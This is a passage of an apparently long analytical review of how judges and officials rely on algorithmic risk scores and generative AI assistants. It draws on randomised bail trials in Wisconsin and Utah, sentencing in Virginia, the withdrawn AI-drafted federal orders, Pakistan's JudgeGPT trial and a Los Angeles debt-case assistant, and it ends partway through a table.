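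People were no more likely to follow the number when it came from an algorithm. In the third experiment, the participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow it. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm that counted nationality when flagging benefit claimants for scrutiny. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants had little experience of reliable algorithms, unlike the pilots and doctors in earlier research. If so, automation bias might grow as officials get used to a tool that works well.

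In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest predicted performance. Participants were significantly more likely to follow the low prediction when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name than a traditionally Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It happened with both human and algorithmic advice, so the cause seems to be prejudice rather than anything specific to computers.

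Studies of criminal justice show signs of the same thing. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on an algorithm when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. In an earlier study of bail in Kentucky, which Kazim and Tomlinson discuss, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the tool's recommendation and impose harsher conditions when a defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. Part of the gap arose because judges in counties with larger white populations followed the tool more often, but individual judges also treated moderate-risk Black and white defendants differently.

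Selective adherence makes biased data more dangerous. If heavy policing has inflated one group's scores, and judges are least inclined to question high scores for that group, they will fail to correct the errors that most need correcting.

### Why the agreement rate is misleading

Officials in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, although only 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This suggests that officials may follow the tool blindly, but the agreement rate alone does not prove it. If the tool rates most prisoners as low risk and is usually right about them, officials may have good reason to agree nearly every time.

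Two decision-makers can agree often without influencing each other. Suppose a judge who never sees a tool's output is right in 85% of yes-or-no decisions, the tool is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right in 76.5% of cases and both wrong in 1.5%, so they agree in 78%.

A low agreement rate can be just as misleading. In the Spanish mock trials, only 17% of people agreed with the wrong assessment, but the assessment led many more of them to give a wrong verdict. Some agreement also has nothing to do with trust. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically. A judge who has already decided to detain someone and cites a high score in support counts as agreeing with the tool.

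To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know how similar people decide similar cases without the tool. Shaw and Nave had such a comparison group:

| | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People followed 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, but that figure overstates over-reliance because the puzzles were hard. People without a chatbot got 54 out of 100 wrong, and those with a wrong chatbot available got between 68 and 69 wrong. The chatbot therefore caused about 14 extra errors per 100 puzzles, counting people who chose not to consult it.

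A court that wants a similar comparison should assign cases at random. Otherwise, judges might consult the tool mainly in difficult cases, which could make their decisions look worse with it than without it. The court also has to know which decisions were right, which is much harder than with puzzles. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions it may be impossible to identify the correct outcome, and that a single decision cannot prove bias. Judges also consider punishment and deterrence when sentencing, so a harsh sentence after a high score does not show that the judge believed the score. Field studies have so far found little sign that judges over-rely on risk scores, but few of them are of high quality.

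### When a data gap makes a helpful tool harmful

A tool's effect depends on how often it is wrong and how people respond when it is. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any court. Judges working alone are right in 85% of yes-or-no decisions. With a tool, they are right in 97% of the cases where the tool is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. The tool is right 90% of the time for most people, but only 70% of the time for a group that its data represents poorly.

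| Per 1,000 cases | Most people | Poorly represented group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool is right | 900 | 700 |
| Judge is right too (97%) | 873 | 679 |
| Tool is wrong | 100 | 300 |
| Judge is right anyway (40%) | 40 | 120 |
| Correct decisions with the tool | 913 (91%) | 799 (80%) |
| Correct decisions without it | 850 (85%) | 850 (85%) |

The tool prevents 63 errors per 1,000 cases for most people and adds 51 for the poorly represented group. The judges treat its output the same way for both groups, so the harm does not require extra carelessness or prejudice towards the second group.

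If q is the share of cases in which the tool is right, the judges' accuracy with the tool is

0.97 × q + 0.40 × (1 − q) = 0.40 + 0.57q.

This equals 0.85 when q is 0.45/0.57, or about 79%. Below that level, these judges would do better without the tool.

A court could easily overlook the problem. If one case in ten involves the poorly represented group, overall accuracy with the tool is still 90%, compared with 85% for judges alone. The agreement rate would not reveal the problem either. Judges depart from the tool in about 7% of cases for most people and 14% for the poorly represented group, which looks like sensible extra scepticism. But they catch only 40% of the tool's errors in that group, and would have to catch 57% to match their accuracy without the tool. If selective adherence reduced the share they caught to 25%, their accuracy in that group would fall to 75%.

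The result also depends on how well judges decide alone. If they also know less about the second group, and are right only 75% of the time without help, the same flawed tool raises their accuracy to 80%. A court therefore needs to compare decisions made with and without the tool for each group, because neither the tool's accuracy nor the overall average can show which groups are better off with it.

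## What judges have done with risk scores

Dane County in Wisconsin and four counties in Utah agreed to withhold the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in randomly chosen cases so that researchers could compare decisions made with and without it. Courts rarely agree to such trials, and these are the best evidence on how much a risk score changes judges' decisions.

### Two randomised trials

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk in Dane County numbered criminal cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, the commissioner deciding on bail received a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. Odd-numbered cases had no printout. The commissioner then chose between a signature bond (release on a written promise to return) and cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*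 that prosecutors could not steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew the pending numbers.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. This rate is weak evidence of heavy reliance, because commissioners who had not seen the printout agreed with its recommendation about as often. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that in the first 1,891 cases, commissioners agreed with the recommendation 69.9% of the time without the printout and 75.5% with it. Seeing the PSA therefore raised agreement on the basic choice by about 5.6 percentage points.

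Errors are harder to count, because nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment offers a way around this selective labels problem. In counts published by Imai and colleagues, 211 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA (22.4%) got a signature bond and were then arrested for a new crime, compared with 202 of 948 (21.3%) in the group with the PSA. Mistaken releases therefore fell by 1.1 points, while correct releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would not be arrested for a new crime if given a signature bond, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points.

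Adding the two gives about 1.7 points fewer errors, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant change in errors about new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. But the 1.7-point figure has a simple margin of error of about 7 points either way, so these cases are consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. Across all defendants, 28% of the PSA group were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% of the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

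The researchers' best guess is that the PSA was poor at sorting people by risk in Dane County and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If they are right about bail, crime could hardly have fallen even if the score had been perfect and commissioners had used it perfectly. The unchanged crime rate is therefore weak evidence of how well commissioners used the PSA.

In Utah, judges make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. One might expect them to lean harder on a score, since they never hear from the defendant or a lawyer. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases there. The table compares the two trials. (The Utah figures for cases where both opposed release are what remains after subtracting the other three.)

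| Share of cases | Dane, no PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, with PSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both for release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Both against release | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Only the PSA for release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Only the judge for release | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by almost the same amount in Dane County and Utah, even though Dane County's commissioners had been more lenient than those recommendations and Utah's judges far harsher. Without the PSA, Utah judges imposed cash bail on about 80% of the people for whom it would have recommended release, and with it they still did so for about 72%.

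### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for diversion from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. People in these two groups have almost the same record, so the recommendation is the likely reason for any sharp difference in their sentences.

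Nonviolent offenders just below the risk-score cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

Comparing offenders on either side of the cutoff score shows that the recommendation mattered, but not whether the reform as a whole changed anything. To test that, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders before and after the reform, and with offenders it did not cover. Judges had shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high scores, leaving the total for nonviolent offenders about the same. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

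This was partly because judges were reluctant to imprison young people, who tend to get high scores since age strongly predicts crime. The reform raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy, which means many of these overrides were probably not mistakes about risk.

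Virginia designed its scheme for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for people with high risk scores, and those just above the relevant threshold got sentences 34% longer than those just below. Yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected them from blame for being lenient, which fits the blame-avoidance explanation of why people follow tools.

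In the published version of the article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again conclude that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

### Bail in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using records of more than a million criminal cases, according to the American Judges Association's summary (2017). Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more people before trial and then drifted back to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Nobody supervised how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

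Missed court dates and pretrial crime both rose. Releasing more people is likely to cause some increase, so the rise does not prove that judges released the wrong people. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for trends that already differed between regions. The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because other things in Kentucky may have changed at the same time as the law. It is useful for its long follow-up, which showed that the first months of a reform can be a poor guide to how judges will use a tool later.

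### Overrides by 62 bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides in 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. The 62 judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

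Judges responded to the tool, and the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation switched from release to detention. The question was whether overriding the tool made their decisions more accurate.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that strict judges would not look accurate just because they released fewer people. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in their bail study, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released.

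By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. The researchers estimate, with large uncertainty, that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random.

This seems to contradict Ben-Michael and colleagues' finding that in Dane County, following the PSA automatically would have been less accurate than the commissioners' decisions. The results differ partly because the PSA was stricter than the commissioners. Among cases without a printout, it would have recommended cash bail in 36.5%, while commissioners imposed it in 25.2%. Most people do not commit a new crime, so a stricter rule will lead to more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people well. Holding the release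 rate fixed removes that disadvantage. The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own tool using data on local defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used a national tool that seems to have suited the county poorly.

### Laboratory studies and pooled results

Most participants in laboratory studies have been lay people recruited online. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who saw a tool's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the tool alone, which is some evidence of under-reliance. Participants in such experiments usually read a short list of relevant facts, whereas a judge may also have a police report and a victim's statement. Participants also do not risk a newspaper story about someone they released.

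Reviews that pool field studies suggest somewhat larger effects than the Dane County trial. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37% when courts and other agencies adopted risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this effect small, though it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. A better reason to doubt the finding is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Places that adopt a risk tool are often trying to reduce their jail population in other ways too.

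### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the Dane County result, frequent overrides and the scores' fading influence in Virginia. They think this should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. Their review mainly covers research up to 2025, but the newer Utah results fit their conclusion well.

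The randomised trials allow a rough upper limit on wrong choices caused by following the PSA, since these cannot be more common than the choices it changed. If seeing the PSA never pushed a commissioner in Dane County away from its recommendation, it changed the choice between bond and bail in about 5.6% of cases, or up to 9.5% allowing for sampling error. This limit applies only to that county and doesn't cover the size of the bail or the conditions of release, but it is much more informative than the agreement rate of about 70%.

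#### Averages that cancel out

A small average effect can hide larger effects in opposite directions. In the early Dane County data, commissioners imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. With the PSA, the rate fell from 21% to 16% for women and rose from 26% to 28% for men. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky. These differences could be due to chance, and the final results showed no significant change in the measures of racial fairness.

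The change for people with a score of 5 is harder to dismiss. Commissioners denied a signature bond to 13 more in every 100 of these people when they saw the PSA than when they did not. If the PSA did sort risk poorly in Dane County, the commissioners were acting on a weak signal, which would be consistent with over-reliance. But nobody can say which of the extra denials were wrong, and some may have been right for other reasons.

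Reliance can also vary over time and between courts. In their study of judicial elections, Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election followed more of the tool's detention recommendations, but misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions apparently did little for public safety. In Virginia, judges in one group of courts responded to the scores much more strongly than judges elsewhere, a difference not visible in the statewide average.

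This objection has some force. Most judges in these places probably did not follow the scores blindly, because agreement with the scores would then have risen far more than it did. But the averages do not rule out over-reliance by particular judges or for particular defendants.

#### Other countries and other tools

The evidence also comes almost entirely from the United States, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge, and from a handful of simple tools. A judge who receives the PSA can see all nine facts behind the score and notice that it ignores, for example, the defendant's job, which makes the score fairly easy to disagree with. A tool that hides its reasoning, or one that gives reasons in persuasive prose, might affect judges very differently.

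If the scores in Virginia and Kentucky lost influence because judges found them unhelpful, a more accurate tool might keep its influence for longer. The existing studies cannot test this because they follow judges who often overrode their tools. The studies are good evidence only about simple American risk scores.

#### Prison staff and police in Spain

Prison staff in Catalonia who assess prisoners with the RisCanvi tool disagree with it 3.2% of the time, far below the 18% overall override rate in the mid-Atlantic city. But their low rate of disagreement does not show that a judge who later reads the assessment will accept it. Nor can judges' behavior be inferred from how often Spanish police accept ratings from VioGén, which estimates the risk of further violence against victims of domestic abuse, because police are deciding how to protect someone and work under different rules.

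In the mid-Atlantic city, two kinds of official used the same tool. Pretrial services officers could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Judges, who could override for any reason, did so more than twice as often. Officials who need permission to disagree with a tool will probably disagree less, though the rules may not explain the whole gap because the officers and judges had different jobs.

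Figures like Catalonia's can also overstate how often people agree with a tool. If the person who fills in the tool's form also decides whether to accept the result, that person can change a doubtful answer instead of overriding the score, and the records will then show agreement.

The Spanish tools are therefore a reason to study staff as well as judges. A biased or careless assessment by prison staff or police can still reach a court as part of the file, and a judge may not know that a score influenced the assessment.

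### When overriding a score helps

In the mid-Atlantic city, stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often for people with similar scores and records. Angelova and colleagues argue that the judges differed in how they used information the tool did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warning signs in the pretrial report that did predict misconduct. In a survey, the stronger judges said they cared more about mental health, drug problems and whether a person could afford bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors, including race.

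The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, they released a smaller share of their other defendants. The drop reached about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The stronger judges showed no such pattern. Such a case gives a judge almost no information about the next defendant, so these overrides added errors that the tool would not have made.

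The better judges are difficult to identify in advance. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, the only significant difference among the characteristics the researchers checked. Telling all judges to override less would probably have improved average performance in this city, but it would have suppressed good overrides as well as bad ones.

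Imai and colleagues warn that raw comparisons of outcomes in Utah cannot settle whether judges' decisions were correct, which makes overrides hard to evaluate. In the group without the PSA, among people for whom it would have recommended release, police later arrested or cited for a new crime 9.8% of those the judges released and 14.0% of those given cash bail. The judges may have spotted real danger in the arresting officers' statements. Cash bail may also have made matters worse, for instance if people lost their jobs while they sat in jail.

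Whether an override is good also depends on what the law lets the judge consider. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could lawfully consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so an override that increased misconduct at the same release rate failed by that legal standard. Sentencing judges weigh more than these risks, so when a judge in Virginia was lenient with a 19-year-old who had a high score, the sentence may have been right even if the risk of another crime was high.

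After Virginia introduced risk scores, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but judges were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in the gap statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate one. Their simulations suggest that the gap might also have widened slightly if judges had followed every recommendation.

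In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared how often judges released white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced. Most judges were neither more accurate nor fairer than the tool, but those who were more accurate also tended to be fairer, so accuracy and fairness did not generally conflict in that city.

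## What judges have done with generative AI

Unlike a risk score, which gives a judge one number to accept or reject, a generative assistant can write the ruling itself, so its mistakes can reach the parties as part of the ruling. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after AI-assisted drafts with serious errors appeared on the public record.

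### The withdrawn orders in New Jersey and Mississippi

On 30 June 2025 the court of Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to the judge about errors in the opinion. Chuck Grassley, chairman of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in his own letter (Grassley, 2025). According to him, the opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. He wrote that it also misquoted earlier rulings, citing passages they did not contain, and reported that courts had let cases go ahead when they had dismissed them.

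Those misreported outcomes made the investors' position look stronger than it was. In August Neals issued a replacement opinion that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, so the errors may not have affected the result. But a judge who has seen a draft may find it hard to abandon its conclusion.

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate's court issued the Mississippi order, which temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law, made factual claims the record did not support and mentioned four people unconnected to the case. Wingate replaced the order and at first called the mistakes "clerical".

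Both judges explained what had happened only after Grassley asked. The table summarises the accounts that Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) gave in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office.

| | New Jersey | Mississippi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, against the judge's verbal ban | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, for help with drafting |
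| What went wrong | An early draft went on the docket without the usual rounds of review | The same |
| Who found the errors | The defendants' lawyers | The state's lawyers |
| Time on the docket | 23 days | 3 days |
| What changed | A written ban and tighter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printouts of all cited cases |

Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it appeared. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

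In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley warned against "overreliance on artificial assistance". That description may fit the intern and the clerk, who put unchecked output into a draft, though they may have expected reviewers to catch any mistakes. It fits the judges less clearly. If they never read the drafts, the problem was more that they lost control of what their chambers published than that they trusted AI too much.

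The new rules only partly address the errors. Neals's written ban repeats a rule that the intern had already broken, so the tighter review probably matters more. In Mississippi, printing the cited cases would expose an invented ruling, but the known errors concerned the parties, the facts and the wording of a statute. The second clerk will catch such errors only by comparing the draft with the case file and the statute. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors said courts had more to gain from embracing the technology.

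These two orders are little evidence of how often AI errors get into rulings. Their errors came to light because the lawyers on the other side knew what their clients had said and who was in the case. Where one side has no lawyer, such errors may go unnoticed. In Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, the law professor Christina Frohock points out that nobody can compel judges to explain them.

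### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran a trial to find out how judges use a generative assistant in ordinary work. The participants were 1,559 volunteers from 118 district courts in Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers built the assistant, JudgeGPT, on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. Its answers have footnotes that a judge can open to read the source.

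The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and targeted training, six evening lectures on using the tool for research, summaries and drafting, and on checking its answers. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group got only the general course.

| | JudgeGPT and targeted training | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
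| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Prompts per judge after 40 weeks | Over 200 | Under 50 | None |
| Say they use generative AI for work at least weekly | 68% | About 60% | 55% |

Training clearly increased use, although some of the early prompts were for assignments in the targeted course that required AI. The number of people logging in to JudgeGPT later fell, from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 with accounts. Some users may have switched to newer chatbots.

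The last row of the table shows that many judges in the control group were using other AI tools. A detection program classed about 15% of the text in their judgments as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever AI the other judges found for themselves, rather than with work done entirely by hand.

#### Resolved cases

The trial's best-known result, a 6.3% rise in resolved cases, does not come from comparing the three groups. The court statistics end in December 2024, but two of the groups, including the control group, started only in February 2025. Pakistan also publishes these statistics by district, not by judge.

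Mehmood and colleagues instead calculated what share of each district's judges were among the first 487 to start the targeted training, in March 2024. They checked whether districts with a higher share had a larger increase in resolved cases that year. In the median district, where the share was 20%, they estimated an increase of 1,848 resolved cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

The estimate has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but for several reasons it is less trustworthy than that suggests. A district's share depended partly on how many of its judges had volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may differ from others. However, the researchers found that districts with high and low shares had looked similar before the training.

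The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The researchers calculated that each trained judge resolved about 38 additional cases a month, a third more than usual. But in the first six months, before other judges received access, users averaged only about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT. Each conversation would have had to lead to almost four additional decisions.

Pakistani courts resolved almost 5 million cases in 2024, up from 3.3 million in 2023. A few hundred judges with a chatbot could not account for a rise that large, so something else must have contributed. The analysis allows for an equal rise in every district, but busy districts presumably gained many more cases than quiet ones. The paper's summary statistics also list 48 as the highest share of trained judges in any district, although a share cannot exceed 1. If that is more than a misprint, a few large districts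 could have dominated the result.

The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out any one region, which is somewhat reassuring. An assistant quite plausibly helps overworked judges with little support staff finish more cases. But the 6.3% figure is shaky, and so is the researchers' estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar it costs to run, because that estimate depends on the same analysis.

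#### Appeals and writing quality

Judges could resolve more cases by rushing or copying bad answers, so the researchers looked at appeals. These fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases in the median district, from an average of 19, a drop of under 1% that could be chance. The figures cover only appeals within the district courts, and it will take years to learn how many rulings higher courts reverse.

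Appeal rates are a poor measure of over-reliance. A mistake leads to an appeal only if the losing side notices it, believes it changed the result and can afford to challenge it. Suppose JudgeGPT led trained judges to make 10 additional wrong rulings per 1,000, and one in ten of those rulings was appealed. In a district where a fifth of the judges had the training, this would add 0.2 appeals per 1,000 cases, or about 1% more than usual. Almost any other change in the district could hide an increase that small. A confident, well-written judgment may even discourage people from appealing when its reasoning is wrong.

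To measure writing quality, the researchers had another language model compare earlier and later judgments that each judge had submitted through the courses. The model rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% for judges in the control group. This difference, too, could be due to chance. Length and readability hardly changed, and tests for biased language about women or religion found no clear effect.

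Two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 of the same pairs. They agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model 71% of the time, so the model's ratings seem to be about as good as a lawyer's. However, the model and the lawyers read only the judgments, so they could tell whether a judgment was clear and well argued, but not whether a witness had said what it reported. A lawyer grading the withdrawn CorMedix opinion this way would have had no reason to doubt the quotations from the defendants.

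To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have needed to know when JudgeGPT was wrong and what the judge did next. They had the chat logs but classified only the judges' prompts, without JudgeGPT's answers. They do not report how often its answers were wrong or how often judges opened the footnotes. They warn in the paper's ethics appendix that access to AI without targeted training may lower the quality of opinions, but they found no sign of this in the trial. The estimate for judges who had access without that training was positive, though very uncertain.

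#### What the judges asked for

On average, 40% of a judge's conversations with JudgeGPT included a general legal question, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family case. Judges asked it to improve existing text in 17% of conversations, to write new text in 15% and to find legal sources in 12%.

In about 8% of conversations, judges asked what to decide. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and then asked, "what should be the fate of case?" These requests came mainly from a minority, since they made up less than 1% of conversations for half of the judges. A broader category accounted for 18% of conversations and included any in which judges handed over the decision, the reasoning or the drafting of an order with little guidance beyond the facts. Judges may still ignore the answers they get, but over-reliance would do the most damage in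 these conversations.

Judges who received targeted training used JudgeGPT relatively more for improving text and summarising documents, and relatively less for general legal questions, which the training had described as risky. But they also used it at least four times as much as judges who had taken only the general course. Because they made up most of the users, general questions must still have accounted for close to 40% of their conversations, so each of them probably asked more of these questions in total than a judge in the other group.

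### Debt cases in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues could measure over-reliance directly in their Los Angeles study because they had worked out the correct answers first. Their tool, the Default Assistant, checks whether a company that has bought a debt meets seven legal requirements for winning by default. For each requirement, a language model selects quotations from the case file, and a program confirms that they appear there. The model then writes a recommendation from the confirmed quotations, and the reviewer can open the source page for each one.

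The researchers began by auditing 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a serious defect, such as a debt that was too old, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the company should have received less money, and 32% needed corrections before the court ruled. The court reviews up to 30,000 such requests a year, so it may grant over a thousand judgments a year that it should have refused. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases there, so there is rarely an opposing lawyer to point out a mistake.

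For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes. They then randomly assigned them to review 12 files each, either with or without the Default Assistant. (The results cover 204 reviews per group, exactly what 17 students would produce, so they may come from only about half of the 66.)

Average accuracy rose 5.3 percentage points with the assistant, from about 88% to 94%. Students using it also took 26% less time per requirement. For defendants, though, the number of defects that reviewers catch matters more than overall accuracy.

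| Type of defect | Number in the files | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should prevent a judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Needs correction first | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The assistant helped a lot with inflated amounts and very little with the other two types. Judging by the published accuracy rates, students with the assistant made roughly 75 fewer errors than students without it, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Reducing false alarms helps courts avoid rejecting valid claims, but it doesn't help people facing invalid ones.

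#### How often students followed wrong advice

Across the 204 reviews, about 104 of the assistant's 1,428 recommendations were wrong. The students who used it caught most of these errors. But students who reviewed the same files without it did slightly better on the answers it had wrong, so the students who used it over-relied on it in the strict sense.

Students with the assistant also rejected good advice. They made about 90 errors in total. They caught most of the wrong recommendations, so fewer than 52 of those errors can have come from following one. The rest, at least 38, must have come from rejecting correct recommendations.

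The assistant's benefits outweighed this harm because it was right about 93% of the time. Suppose the students were right in 97% of cases where the assistant was right and 55% of cases where it was wrong, which fits the published totals. If the assistant were right only about 80% of the time, the students' accuracy would fall to 88%, the same as without help. If it were used in a county with different forms and its accuracy fell below that 80% level, students who trusted it just as much would do better without it.

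#### Students and court staff

The students had up to ten minutes per file, while court staff have about four on average. With less time, staff might not open the quoted pages and might follow more wrong recommendations. But unaided staff might miss so many defects in four minutes that the assistant would help them more than it helped the students. Students with the assistant spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, or a little over four minutes for all seven, which suggests that the court's schedule would still be tight.

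Even without AI, the students caught 8 of the 11 most serious defects. The court had granted judgment in all of these cases. The students had more time than court staff and an explicit checklist, which staff do not normally use, so a checklist alone might prevent many wrong judgments. Staff have far more experience than the students, but they would use the assistant for months instead of one evening, and might stop checking it as they came to trust it. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court that could test this.

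The researchers' name-swapping test found almost no difference in the assistant's accuracy, but it did not include human reviewers. It cannot show whether reviewers would more readily accept a wrong recommendation against some defendants, as participants in the Dutch experiment more readily accepted low predictions for a teacher with a Moroccan name.

### Tasks where checking is faster than doing

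The Los Angeles students followed fewer than half of the assistant's wrong recommendations, while people who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed 80% of its wrong answers. The students' legal training and checklist probably helped, but the assistant's recommendations were also easier to check. The students could open a page and look for a date, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could check an answer only by solving the reasoning puzzle themselves.

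The time savings fit this explanation. Students saved about a third of their time on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment or the balance of the debt. They saved only 7% on finding the credit agreement, which is usually in an obvious place, and 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. These two smaller savings could be due to chance.

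Suppose a task takes t minutes without AI and checking the tool's answer takes c minutes. If a share w of the answers is wrong and the person then has to do the task from scratch, the average time with the tool is

c + w × t.

A generative AI tool saves a judge time only if checking its answers and redoing the wrong ones takes less time, on average, than working without it. If one answer in ten is wrong, finding a date that takes 5 minutes without the tool and half a minute to check on the quoted page takes an average of 1 minute with it. At the same error rate, a legal question that takes 60 minutes to research and 55 to check properly takes an average of 61 minutes with the tool, 1 minute more than without it. A judge in that position can save time only by checking less, which is how over-reliance starts.

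| Task | How to check the result | Faster than doing it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a date or amount in a file | Open the quoted page | Yes |
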